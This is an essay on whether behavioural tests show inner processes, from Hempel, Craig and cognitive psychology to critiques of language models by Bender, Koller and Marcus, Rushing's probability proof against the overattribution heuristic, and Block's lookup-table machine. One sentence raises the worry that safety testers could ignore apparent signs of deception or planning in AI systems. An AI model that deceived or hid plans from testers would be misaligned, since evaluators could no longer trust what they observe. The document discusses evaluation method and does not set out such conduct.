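### The theoretician's dilemma

Even a true claim about inner processes might be unnecessary. Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, built an argument for this conclusion from remarks by Hull and Skinner:

1. The purpose of a theory is to connect observations with one another.
2. If its theoretical terms achieve this, a law that connects the observations directly could replace them, so they are unnecessary.
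3. If its theoretical terms don't achieve this, they are certainly unnecessary.
4. They either achieve it or they don't, so they are unnecessary in any case.

The second premise is surprising. Skinner defended it with a causal chain of three links, such as hours without food, hunger and eating. If the hours determine the hunger and the hunger determines the eating, then the hours determine the eating, and a psychologist can leave out the hunger. Hempel gave an example from physics. A solid object floats on a liquid if its specific gravity, which is its weight divided by its volume, is less than the liquid's. We can drop the term "specific gravity" and write "weight divided by volume" instead.

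The term "specific gravity" was easy to replace because it can be defined in terms of things we can measure. Electrons and most other entities in scientific theories can't be defined that way. But in 1953 the logician William Craig published a theorem which implies that almost any precisely stated theory can be replaced by one that contains only observational terms and has exactly the same observational consequences.

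To construct it, one has a machine list everything that follows from the original theory and keeps only the sentences about observable things. The result is an endless list of everything the theory implies about observations. It may not yet be a proper set of axioms, because there must be a way to settle whether any given sentence is an axiom, and someone waiting for a sentence to appear on an endless list may never learn whether it will.

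Ketland explains in *Craig's Theorem* how Craig solved this problem. Craig writes the first sentence on the list once, the second twice, the third three times and so on, joining the copies with "and". If "iron rusts in damp air" is third, the axiom is "iron rusts in damp air and iron rusts in damp air and iron rusts in damp air". The repetition doesn't change the meaning, but it records the sentence's place on the list. Anyone can check whether this is an axiom by counting the three copies, generating the list up to its third sentence and comparing that sentence with the repeated one.

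The result is of little practical use because the new theory has infinitely many axioms, and nobody can produce them without the old theory. A theory that a language model multiplies by adding partial products would become an endless list of statements such as "given 17 × 24, it answers 408". Ketland quotes the philosopher Hartry Field, who called the method "bizarre trickery" and complained that it explains nothing by a small number of basic principles.

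Hempel accepted Craig's theorem but rejected the conclusion of the dilemma. One reason was that theories are simpler than Craig's replacements and suggest new research. His more interesting reason was that the argument covers only what follows from a theory with certainty, whereas scientists also use theories to make predictions that are only probable.

His example was a small theory of white phosphorus, which says that it smells like garlic, dissolves in turpentine, in vegetable oils and in ether, and burns the skin. It also bursts into flame in air warmer than 30°C. If a chemist finds a substance with all five symptoms, it is probably, but not certainly, white phosphorus, so the chemist predicts that it will burst into flame at 35°C. Craig's version of the theory doesn't support this prediction, because nothing about flames follows with certainty from the symptoms. The theory's only observational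 consequences are logical truths, such as "a thing either smells like garlic or doesn't".

A sceptic could restore the prediction by adding a rule that things with these five symptoms usually burst into flame above 30°C. But without the theory, nobody would have had a reason to adopt the rule before seeing such a substance burn.

*Craig's Theorem and Scientific Instrumentalism* rejects Hempel's argument from probable predictions and holds instead that Craig's method loses the power to explain. It considers ten accounts of explanation and finds that, on every one, the replacement can explain less than the original theory. Hempel later came to doubt the picture of theories behind his paper. Lutz, in *On Hempel on Hempel*, quotes a lecture in which Hempel calls it "misleading in several respects", though "not strictly untenable". Still, the phosphorus example gives a fair way to judge a theory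 of inner processes, by whether it leads people to expect something they have not yet seen and would not otherwise have expected.

### What inner processes earned psychology

Some psychological theories passed this test well. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler published an experiment, which Konigsberg describes in detail, on how people compare shapes. They showed people pairs of line drawings of three-dimensional block structures and asked whether the two structures were the same. In some pairs both drawings showed the same structure from different angles, and in the others one structure was the mirror image of the other.

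The time people took to compare the two drawings rose linearly with the angle between them, by about one second for every 60 degrees. The slope was the same whether the structure had turned in the plane of the picture or in depth. If people had compared lists of features, such as the number of blocks in each arm, the angle should not have mattered. The natural explanation is that they turned one shape in their minds until it matched the other.

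The straight-line relation between angle and response time rules out many theories. Konigsberg thinks it settles the question, but another process might also take longer at larger angles. The further evidence that Lynn Cooper and Shepard found in 1973 was therefore important. People took intermediate times over partly rotated figures, and the experimenters could prime them to rotate in a particular direction.

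Skinner's 1950 paper had dismissed response time, the measurement that made this discovery possible. He found that a trained pigeon's response time stayed at about a third of a second even when other conditions changed, and that it depended largely on how the bird stood while it waited, so he preferred to count responses. This was reasonable for a study of learning in pigeons, but counting responses would never have revealed mental rotation. Without some idea of what might be happening inside a person, psychologists had little reason to plot response time against angle.

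George Sperling's 1960 experiment is an even clearer case of a successful prediction. He showed people twelve letters, in three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. They could usually name only four or five. Sperling suspected that they briefly remembered all twelve but forgot most of them while reporting the first few. So he sounded a tone after the letters had gone, to tell people which row to report. If they had no brief memory of all the letters, the tone should not help. If that memory was permanent, the tone should help however late it came. If it faded quickly, an early tone should help much more than a late one. People could name nearly all of the chosen row when the tone came immediately, and fewer letters as the delay grew.

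In a 1958 language test, Jean Berko showed children a picture of an imaginary creature called a "wug", and then a picture of two of them. The children called them "wugs". They could not have memorised this plural, because no one had ever said it to them. Berko also tested possessives and past tenses with invented words, and children as young as four did well. Children also make mistakes such as "goed" and "mouses", which they are unlikely to have copied from adults. In both cases they seem to be applying a rule.

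Rules of this kind were central to Chomsky's case against Skinner. According to Konigsberg, Chomsky thought a theory of stimulus and response could not explain how children form and understand sentences they have never heard, how they learn to do this with very little explicit teaching, or why they arrive at the same grammar although they hear different speech. Chomsky concluded that a child must bring some internal structure to learning a language.

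A follower of Skinner could say that the child generalises from "dogs" and "cats" to "wugs", much as Skinner thought that a pigeon trained to match colours might match a new one. But "generalisation" does not explain why children settle on this pattern out of the many that would fit a handful of words, and a good explanation would come close to describing a rule. Language models, however, have learned to write endless new sentences without anyone building a grammar into them, so the ability to form new sentences does not show that grammar is innate. The models are weaker evidence against Chomsky's point about teaching, because they learn from far more text than any child hears.

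All the evidence in these experiments was behavioural. Shepard and Metzler recorded judgements and response times, Sperling recorded the letters people named, and Berko recorded what children said. The experiments' success counts against Watson's ban on theorising about inner processes, but it is consistent with both the milder version of methodological behaviourism and the weak form of the thesis about machines.

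### A cognitive revolution for AI evaluation

Konigsberg argues that the testing of AI systems needs the change that psychology went through in the late 1950s. He thinks that researchers inherited from Turing the assumption that behaviour is sufficient evidence of intelligence, and that they now treat a good score on a test labelled "reasoning" as proof of reasoning. He compares this to a remark by the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. Konigsberg wants to keep behavioural evidence but stop treating it as enough. He makes four proposals:

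1. Testers should separate claims about performance from claims about constructs. "GPT-4 achieves 86% on MMLU", a test covering 57 academic subjects, is a claim about performance. "GPT-4 demonstrates broad language understanding" is a claim about a construct and needs evidence of its own.
2. Researchers should collect evidence about the process that produces an answer. They can examine a model's internals, disable parts of it, alter its inputs, or test whether what it learned in one domain carries over to another.
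3. They should develop theories that predict how different mechanisms would behave, and design tests on which the predictions differ.
4. They should follow a model's abilities through training as well as testing the finished model. Sudden jumps, or a period in which performance gets worse before it improves, might reveal how the model learns.

His third proposal is the closest to what Sperling did, but his example shows how hard it is to carry out. He suggests testing a model on problems with a familiar structure and new content, and on problems with a new structure and familiar content. He expects a model that reasons to do well on the first kind and struggle with the second, and a model that memorises to do the reverse. But a model that had memorised whole problems might fail both kinds, and a very good reasoner might pass both. Sperling could work out clearly what each theory of memory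 predicted, but nobody yet has such exact theories of reasoning and memorisation in language models.

Some of what Konigsberg calls evidence about process is also behaviour. He is right that an account which recorded only whether answers were correct would have missed mental rotation, but the response times that revealed it are behaviour too. When researchers alter a problem's wording and find that a model's score drops, they have compared two behavioural results. Much of his programme therefore consists of better behavioural experiments, which a defender of the weak thesis can support. It isn't clear that a philosophical assumption is what holds researchers back, since many of them also lack access to the weights of leading models.

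Konigsberg admits that the comparison with psychology has limits. In psychology, everyone agreed that people had inner processes, and the dispute was over whether science could study them. With AI systems, it is an open question whether their computations count as reasoning or representation in more than a metaphorical sense. He argues that this is a reason to investigate, because behaviour alone can't settle the question. He also accepts that methods for examining a model's internals are too immature to replace behavioural tests, and that people who only want to know whether a system works in the conditions they tested don't need a theory of how it works. He thinks they do need one when they use the system in conditions they haven't tested.

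### Costs and gains

People who explain behaviour by inner processes take on at least three distinct costs:

- Misdirected attention. Developers who blame a model's mistakes on a missing world model may spend months trying to give it one when clearer questions would have removed most of the mistakes.
- Tests that assume their answer. Skinner objected to locking a rat's lever until the signal came, so that the rat could not respond too early. The experimenter expected responses to follow the signal, and the apparatus made sure that they did. Similarly, a tester who counts a model as reasoning only if it writes out its steps will find that every reasoning model writes out its steps.
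- Slow revision. A theorist can rescue a vague construct by giving it a new property whenever the facts are awkward, as MacCorquodale and Meehl thought had happened with libido. Researchers who have spent years on a construct also have a motive to keep it.

In return, a good theory offers two things that a record of past answers does not:

- Explanation of errors. Suppose a model says that 17 × 24 is 388, which is 20 too low. One possible explanation is that it adds 17 × 20 to 17 × 4 but forgets to carry the 2 from 7 × 4, so that it gets 48 instead of 68.
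- Prediction of new cases. If this explanation is right, the model should answer 558 when asked for 17 × 34, which is also 20 too low. It should get 12 × 24 right, because 2 × 4 leaves nothing to carry. If it correctly answers 578 to the first question, the explanation is probably wrong.

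## Whether a theory may overrule a passed test

If a model that supposedly forgets to carry gives the correct answer, 578, to a problem that requires carrying, most people would give up the theory. Some critics of AI would sooner discount the answer. They hold that passing a test is no evidence of a general ability, such as understanding language, unless the system has some feature that the ability requires. Rushing calls this rule the overattribution heuristic and finds it in two well-known critiques of neural networks. The required feature is a connection between words and the world in one critique and symbolic representations in the other.

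### Bender and Koller's octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) separate the form of language from its meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) that each join an expression to an intent that people use it to convey. For example, one pair joins "Open the window!" to the wish that someone open a particular window. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. A model that learns only by predicting text is trained on expressions but no intents, so Bender and Koller argue that it cannot learn which belong together, however much text it is trained on.

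"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and never sees the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar messages. A may not notice anything odd. Then a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what any of these words refer to.

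Bender and Koller gave the bear prompt to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. One reply recommended punching the bear with a stick and then running to the store. They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It gave a wrong number four times and no number once. They concluded that GPT-2 could not do this sum and argued that neither could "any pure LM", meaning any model that learns from text alone.

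In one passage, Bender and Koller let their theory overrule a passed test in advance. Some programs learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any paired sentences. Bender and Koller admitted that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation software, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggested it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding either language.

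### Marcus and symbols

In *Deep Learning* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that neural networks lack the symbolic representations needed for real generalisation. Symbols stand for things and combine according to rules. Anyone who understands that x + 0 = x can apply it to a number they have never seen, because x can stand for any number. Sentences also have structure. "The dog that bit the postman ran away", for example, contains one clause inside another. Marcus thought that networks had no direct way to represent such structure and had to rely on correlations, so he expected them to do well on cases close to their training data and fail on really new ones.

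His example was a program that learned to play Breakout, a video game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. A popular video claimed that after 240 minutes of training the program "realizes" that tunnelling through the wall works best. In a passage that Rushing quotes, Marcus replied that the program "doesn't really understand what a tunnel, or what a wall is". Experimenters who made minor changes to such games often found that the programs' solutions were superficial.

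Both critiques rest on the observation that people see minds in machines too readily. Users formed attachments to Eliza, the imitation psychotherapist, even when they knew it was a program. In 2016 commentators saw genius in a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, but researchers later found that superhuman Go programs could lose to a simple encircling strategy. One response is to ignore performance until a theory gives some reason to take it seriously. Rushing worries that in safety testing, under this rule, testers would ignore apparent signs of deception or planning in any system that lacked the feature the theory required.

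### Four conditions and an absurd result

People often apply the rule lopsidedly, counting a failure against the system but giving it no credit for a pass. This can't be right, because the probability that the system has the ability before a test has to be the average of the probabilities after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely each result is. Take a system that has a 40% chance of having the ability and a 50% chance of passing. If a failure would lower the 40% to 20%, a pass has to raise it to 60%.

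Rushing therefore examines a more careful version. Let H mean that the system has the ability, E that it passes the test, and A that it has the feature the theory requires. The sign ¬ means "not", and P(H|E) is the probability of H given E. The rule then amounts to four conditions:

1. P(H|E) = P(H). A pass by itself does not change the probability of the ability.
2. P(H|A,E) > P(H|A). If the system has the feature, a pass is evidence for the ability.
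3. P(H|¬A,¬E) < P(H|¬A). If the system lacks the feature, a failure is evidence against the ability.
4. P(H|A,E) > P(H|E). Among systems that pass, the ones with the feature are more likely than average to have the ability.

Rushing proves that together the conditions imply P(A|¬E) > P(A|E), although each sounds reasonable to someone who accepts the rule. A system that fails the test is then more likely to have the required feature than one that passes. For example, a dustbin's failure to answer our questions would be evidence that it has words tied to the world, and a student's answers would be evidence that the student does not.

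An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Let P(H|A,E) = 0.8, P(H|A,¬E) = 0.6, P(H|¬A,E) = 0.3, P(H|¬A,¬E) = 0.1 and P(H) = 0.4. By condition 1, the probability of the ability must be 0.4 after a pass, and therefore also 0.4 after a failure. Writing x for P(A|E) and y for P(A|¬E), we get:

0.8x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.4, so x = 0.2

0.6y + 0.1(1 − y) = 0.4, so y = 0.6

If 100 systems pass and 100 fail, the numbers look like this:

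| | Systems that pass | Systems that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Have the feature | 20, of which 16 have the ability | 60, of which 36 have the ability |
| Lack the feature | 80, of which 24 have the ability | 40, of which 4 have the ability |
| Total with the ability | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

In both rows, systems that pass are 20 percentage points more likely to have the ability. The totals can only be equal if a smaller share of passing systems than failing systems have the feature, which cancels this advantage.

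The general proof follows the same path:

1. Since a pass leaves the probability of H unchanged, a failure must too, so P(H|E) = P(H|¬E).
2. P(H|A) is an average of P(H|A,E) and P(H|A,¬E). Condition 2 therefore implies that P(H|A,E) is the larger of the two. By similar reasoning, condition 3 implies P(H|¬A,E) > P(H|¬A,¬E), and condition 4 implies P(H|A,E) > P(H|¬A,E).
3. Now assume that the result is false and that systems that pass have the feature at least as often as systems that fail. With or without the feature, passing systems are more likely to have the ability. They also have at least as large a share of the feature, which itself makes the ability more likely among them. So P(H|E) > P(H|¬E).
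4. This contradicts step 1, so the assumption is wrong and P(A|¬E) > P(A|E).

At least one of the conditions must be rejected, and Rushing argues that it should be condition 1. If we rejected condition 2, for example, hearing sensible sentences from a person whose words are tied to the world would not make us more confident that the person understands them. Condition 1 also fits badly with the critics' own view that the feature helps to produce the ability and the ability helps to produce good answers. If that view is right, good answers are at least weak evidence of both.

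### Very weak evidence

A critic might fall back on the claim that a pass is only weak evidence. Rushing finds this attitude in a 2023 paper by the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick, who wrote that until we can describe a model's mechanisms, its successes and failures "tell us little" about how well it models human language. Her question is narrower than his, because a system could have an ability without exercising it in a human way. She also thinks that ignorance of the mechanisms is just as bad a basis for denying any resemblance to people as for asserting one.

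Let ε be the small amount by which a pass raises the probability of the ability, so that P(H|E) − P(H) = ε. Because P(H) is an average, it follows that:

P(H|E) − P(H|¬E) = ε / P(¬E)

This leaves the critic with two options, and Rushing thinks both are bad. If a fair number of systems fail the test, the ability is only slightly more probable after a pass than after a failure, and in most cases the absurd result returns. For example, if ε is one percentage point and half of all systems fail, the probability of the ability is 41% after a pass and 39% after a failure. With the example's other figures unchanged, the probability of the feature is 22% after a pass and 58% after a failure, which is little better. To avoid the absurdity in this example, the difference in the probability of the ability has to reach 20 percentage points.

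It can reach 20 points while ε stays at one point, but only if at most 5% of systems fail, so the critic has to expect nearly everything to pass. Rushing objects that this makes sophisticated behaviour commonplace in nature.

His objection is weaker for today's leading language models. Almost all of them can answer questions and write poems, so we reasonably learn little when one more does, because the earlier passes led us to expect it. We would learn much more from a failure, which would lower the probability from 40% to about 21%. None of this gives the critic a reason to discount passes in general.

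### Ways around the proof

The proof doesn't apply if we are certain that the system lacks the feature, because "given A" then has no application. If the feature is also strictly necessary for the ability, the probability of the ability is zero and passing a test can't raise it. Bender and Koller come close to this position, because they hold that learning meaning from form alone is impossible in principle, whatever the tests show.

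But if the critic is certain, a failure is no longer evidence either, so the critic cannot cite a model's blunders in support of the theory. Near-certainty is not enough, because a few good performances can overcome even a 1% starting probability, as with the examiner in Turing's viva. It doesn't help to insist that the feature is strictly necessary while remaining unsure whether the model has it. In the example with 100 passing and 100 failing systems, this means replacing 0.3 and 0.1 with zero, and the feature is still less probable after a pass (50%) than after a failure (67%).

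A critic could also say that the dispute is about what understanding is. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), point out that AI researchers often leave it unclear whether good performance constitutes understanding or is only a sign of it. Some accounts also require that a system acquired its ability through the right kind of contact with the thing it is supposed to understand. If understanding "coconut" requires having handled coconuts, the octopus doesn't understand the word even if it designs an excellent catapult. This position is consistent, but it gives no reason to expect the catapult to fail. A critic who wants the theory to bear on what machines can do has to make predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

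The most practical reply to the proof is that this test is uninformative for any system, because the answers were in the training data. A system could then pass from memory whether or not it had the required feature, so conditions 2 and 3 no longer hold and the proof does not apply. This is often a good objection, but it is an objection to the test, and even people who disagree completely about symbols or meaning can settle it by writing new questions. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* adds the broader complaint that most AI benchmarks predict real-world performance poorly. Testers can check that too without first agreeing on a theory of the mind.

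Rushing proposes that testers consider several theories of how a system might produce the behaviour, work out what each theory would lead them to expect, and weigh each by its plausibility. A theory can then make a pass weaker evidence. But a surprising pass should also reduce confidence in the theory, so it matters how well these theories have predicted what machines would do.

### Predictions about meaning

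Bender and Koller deserve credit for making testable predictions. They held that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", a claim that can be checked without settling what passing would mean. Today's chatbots can add three and five and give sensible advice to someone facing a bear with only two sticks. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reports that GPT-4, released in 2023, passed as human in its experiment, as the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment tries to do.

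These successes don't quite refute the prediction, because the most capable models no longer learn from text alone. Cheng and Cotterell (2026) observe in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* that developers now also train models on human judgements of their answers, which carry information about whether communication succeeded. Bender and Koller had allowed that a system might learn meaning from text combined with other data.

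GPT-3, released in 2020, is a cleaner case because it learned only by predicting text. Marcus had published a short list of GPT-2's blunders as evidence that it had no idea what it was talking about. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* reports an informal test of the same examples on GPT-3, which handled all of them well.

Arithmetic is a more direct test. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, cites experiments from 2023 in which small networks learned to add integers, which Bender and Koller had claimed no pure language model could do. He thinks Bender and Koller overlooked how much a learner can gain by preferring simple explanations. The rule of addition is a much simpler account of a million written sums than a list of them. Like the octopus, astronomers could not touch what they were studying, but they still worked out how the planets move.

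Bender and Koller could reply that a written sum includes its answer, so it isn't pure form. They said something similar after arguing that a model could not learn to run Java programs from the code alone. Colleagues pointed out that public code contains many tests that pair an input with its expected output, and Bender and Koller agreed that these tests provide partial grounding, though only for a learner that a developer has equipped to recognise them. But ordinary text is also full of questions with answers and instructions with results. If all of these count as grounding, hardly any real text is pure form, and the theory has little bearing on the models that people actually build.

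Other critics attack the definition of meaning. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) reports a reply by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who think the octopus argument wrongly assumes that meaning consists in referring to things. Many concepts have a meaning without referring to any particular object, as "justice" seems to. This reply only partly succeeds, because Bender and Koller define meaning by what speakers intend, explicitly including intents about abstract or imaginary worlds.

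A part of their argument survives in a more exact form. Cheng and Cotterell proved a limit on how often any listener can recover a speaker's intended meaning from the words alone. Let M be the intended meaning, U the utterance and C the context. H measures uncertainty in bits, and I(M;C|U) is the amount of that uncertainty that the context removes once the listener has the words:

H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

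They borrow Wittgenstein's example of a builder who shouts "Slab!" to his coworkers. Suppose he is equally likely to want any of four things, and everyone on the site can see which. Someone who has only the word faces two bits of uncertainty, all of which the context would remove, and cannot guess correctly more than a quarter of the time. No amount of training text or cleverer processing of the word would help.

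The limit also applies to a person who reads the word in a letter. It shrinks if someone describes the building site in writing, since earlier conversation counts as context. Cheng and Cotterell's theorem is therefore much weaker than the claim that text can't teach meaning at all. But it gives a number for each kind of utterance, and they tested it on artificial languages, colour names, and Mandarin sentences with a pronoun left out.

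### Predictions about grammar

Chomsky thought that children bring some internal structure to language, partly because of how they form questions. To turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front and ask "Is the man who is tall happy?" A learner could easily arrive at the wrong rule, moving the first "is", because this works for simple sentences such as "The man is happy". Chomsky argued that children hear too few revealing examples to rule out mistakes of this kind.

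Mathematical results seemed to support him. Cheng and Cotterell recount a theorem that E. Mark Gold published in 1967 about a learner who hears an endless stream of grammatical sentences but is never told which sentences are ungrammatical. Gold showed that for many kinds of grammar, no method guarantees that the learner will settle on the right one. Learners whose grammar allows too much may never find out, because every sentence they hear fits that grammar. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections of languages a learner can identify this way, and the grammars linguists propose for human languages do not meet her condition.

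The theorems are correct, but they rule out something language models don't do. Gold's learner has to identify the grammar exactly, whereas a language model estimates how probable each sentence is, so the absence of a sentence is also evidence. If a model is trained on millions of questions and none resembles "Is the man who tall is happy?", it can give that pattern a very low probability without anyone labelling the pattern as wrong.

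Piantadosi drew the sweeping conclusion in the title of *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023) because the models had learned grammar from text without built-in grammatical rules. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) is blunter, arguing that if a model can use language well enough to pass a Turing test but does not fit minimalist syntax, Chomsky's later theory of grammar, then "so much the worse for minimalist syntax". The author compares the models with a five-year-old who speaks very well but cannot diagram a sentence's structure.

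The models show that a learner can learn grammar without innate knowledge of it, but Chomsky's theory was about children, who may use a different method. That possibility is no reason to deny that the models have learned English grammar. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to dismiss a model's strategy as not genuinely competent just because it differs from the human one.

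### The proofs of 2026

Marcus's theory faced a harder test in mathematics. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* gives his 2018 list of ten problems with deep learning, several of which bear on proof. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no natural way to handle hierarchical structure and struggled with open-ended inference. He qualified most of the list with "thus far", so later progress does not show that he was wrong about the systems of 2018. But it does bear on his explanation that networks lacked the right kind of representation.

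On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant but has no minus signs. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Fast methods exist for calculating determinants of any size, but the proofs establish that none exists for permanents, because the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix.

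These results avoid the usual objections to a passed test. Nobody had a proof, so the models could not have memorised one. Both proofs also come with versions for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. The overattribution rule exists mainly because people are too easily impressed, and the verdict here did not depend on a person's impression.

A proof of this kind has to hold for matrices of every size, and its arguments nest inside one another, so it seems to require what Marcus thought networks lacked. The networks may have learned to represent symbols, found a way to do without them, or relied on the software around them for part of the proof, and the proofs don't show which. But anyone who thinks that symbolic representation is necessary for such reasoning should now be more confident that these systems have it, and condition 1 of the rule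 would lead them to the opposite conclusion. The proofs are much weaker evidence about ordinary conversation, where a listener has to work out what a particular person means by "Slab!"

### A theory that predicted the errors

Researchers have also made successful predictions from theories of what language models are. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned from the fact that developers train these models mainly to predict the next word of internet text, a task known as autoregression. They compared this approach with biology, where a bird that buries seeds and digs them up months later needs a good memory for places, and experiments show that such birds have one. They predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally difficult rare ones, and better when the correct answer was a probable piece of text, even if the task had only one correct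 answer. They expected the probability of the input to matter too, but less.

The prediction about answers comes from the same formula that McCoy and colleagues use to describe a model's task:

P(output|input) ∝ P(input|output) × P(output)

Their main example is a cipher called rot-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. Someone who decodes it correctly does not need P(output), because only one message fits the letters. But if a model's decoding is slightly uncertain, it will favour messages that people often write. One test message was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", and GPT-4 answered "own" instead of "owl". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's decoding makes the coded letters ten times as likely if the word is "owl" as if it is "own", but "own" is a thousand times as common in that position. The model should then favour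 "own" by a hundred to one.

They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and gave the models only simple instructions, without asking for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4's results include these:

| Task | What varied | Accuracy in the more common or probable case | Accuracy in the rarer or less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
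| Encode in rot-13 | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |
| Join the first or second letters of words | How common the task is | 76% | 3% |
| Sort words from A to Z or Z to A | How common the task is | 80% | 32% |

Web pages mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but they mention ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so the trouble with sorting words from Z to A was probably not that sorting backwards is harder in itself.

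The mistakes were also of the predicted kind. On rot-10, a rare cipher that works like rot-13 but shifts letters by ten places, GPT-4 sometimes produced a famous saying unrelated to the message. For example, it decoded a sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. A person who can decode rot-13 by hand can use the same method for any other shift, so a tester who assumed the same of GPT-4 would have been badly misled.

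McCoy and colleagues did not use their theory to overrule the test. They claimed that some cases are harder for language models than others, but explicitly avoided claiming that models can't do the hard ones. GPT-4's 51% on ordinary sentences still counts as evidence that it could decode rot-13 to some extent. The theory adds a prediction that the score will not carry over to strange sentences or rare ciphers, and the tests needed to check this.

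The theory has held up on at least one newer kind of model. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as joining the second letters of words. But it was still more accurate, and used less written reasoning, when the task or the answer was more probable. These results are two years old, and the size of the effect may be very different in the models of late 2026. A model that writes and runs a short program can decode any shift cipher perfectly. By McCoy and colleagues' own account, the effect should then disappear, because the general probability of an answer matters only while the right answer remains uncertain for the model.

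## Why identical behaviour can come from different mechanisms

A model that decodes a cipher by running a program makes no revealing mistakes, so nobody could tell from its decoded messages whether it had worked out the letters itself. McCoy and colleagues learned something about GPT-4's mechanism only because it failed more often on some messages than on others. Two systems that always succeed can't be told apart this way. How different two systems' mechanisms can be depends on how much of their behaviour is the same. They may share one score, a whole pattern of answers and response times, or everything they could ever do.

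### A machine that looks up its replies

The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described the most extreme case. He wanted to refute the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. His argument has six steps:

1. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite.
2. A large team of programmers could in principle list every such conversation in which one party's replies are sensible. To keep the replies in character, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
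3. A simple machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After the judge's second sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and it continues in this way.
4. The machine can therefore reply sensibly to anything for an hour.
5. It only searches a list, so it is not intelligent.
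6. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence, which also depends on how a system produces its replies.

Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with white on one board and black on the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board. The man's brilliant play is not evidence of his own intelligence.

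Block accepts that a being could be intelligent without thinking as people do. He imagines Martians who behave like us, trade with us and write for our journals, but whose minds work quite differently, and he says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He rules out one kind of mechanism but does not specify which kinds qualify.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes step 5, arguing that the list need not come from human writers. Suppose someone had a program that modelled a human mind, and a second program sped it up by replacing its calculations with stored results. If the second program replaced enough of them, the result would be Block's table. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with thoughts should also credit the faster version with them.

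This makes step 5 less obvious than it looks, but the table's defenders have to explain when the thinking happens. If a program works out 17 × 24 once and stores the answer, 408, we would normally say that it calculated the answer the first time and looked it up after that. Any thinking behind the table's replies could likewise have happened while the original program was filling it in.

### How big the table would be

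Suppose that a whole conversation is 1,000 characters long, or about 200 words, and uses only the 26 letters and the space. The number of possible strings is:

27^1000 ≈ 10^1431

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Even if each atom could store a whole conversation, together they could hold only one string in every 10^1351.

Most of these strings are gibberish that a judge would rarely type. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit per character, which suggests about 2^1000, or 10^301, plausible conversations. The machine also needs only one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge types half of the characters, that leaves about 2^500, or 10^150, entries, which is still 10^70 for every atom in the observable universe.

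In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) used numbers like these to argue that a conversation can rule out the table. A machine could get through one conversation with very little memory if it happened to have stored it. But the judge is free to say anything, so a machine that does well repeatedly must be able to handle a large share of all possible conversations. Shieber compares this to estimating how much of a board is red by throwing darts at it at random. A machine that could handle no more than half of all conversations would have less than a one in 500 chance of handling more than 75 out of 100 random ones.

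He then calculated how much a machine could store. He assumed that one bit needs a region at least 10^−35 metres across, the scale at which physicists expect space itself to become unstable. The universe would then hold about 10^184 bits, which he rounded up to 10^200. A table that size could cover conversations of only about 670 characters, or less than a minute of talk, because 2^670 is roughly 10^200. If he had underestimated the universe's capacity by a factor of 10^1000, the limit would still be about 4,000 characters, or 800 words.

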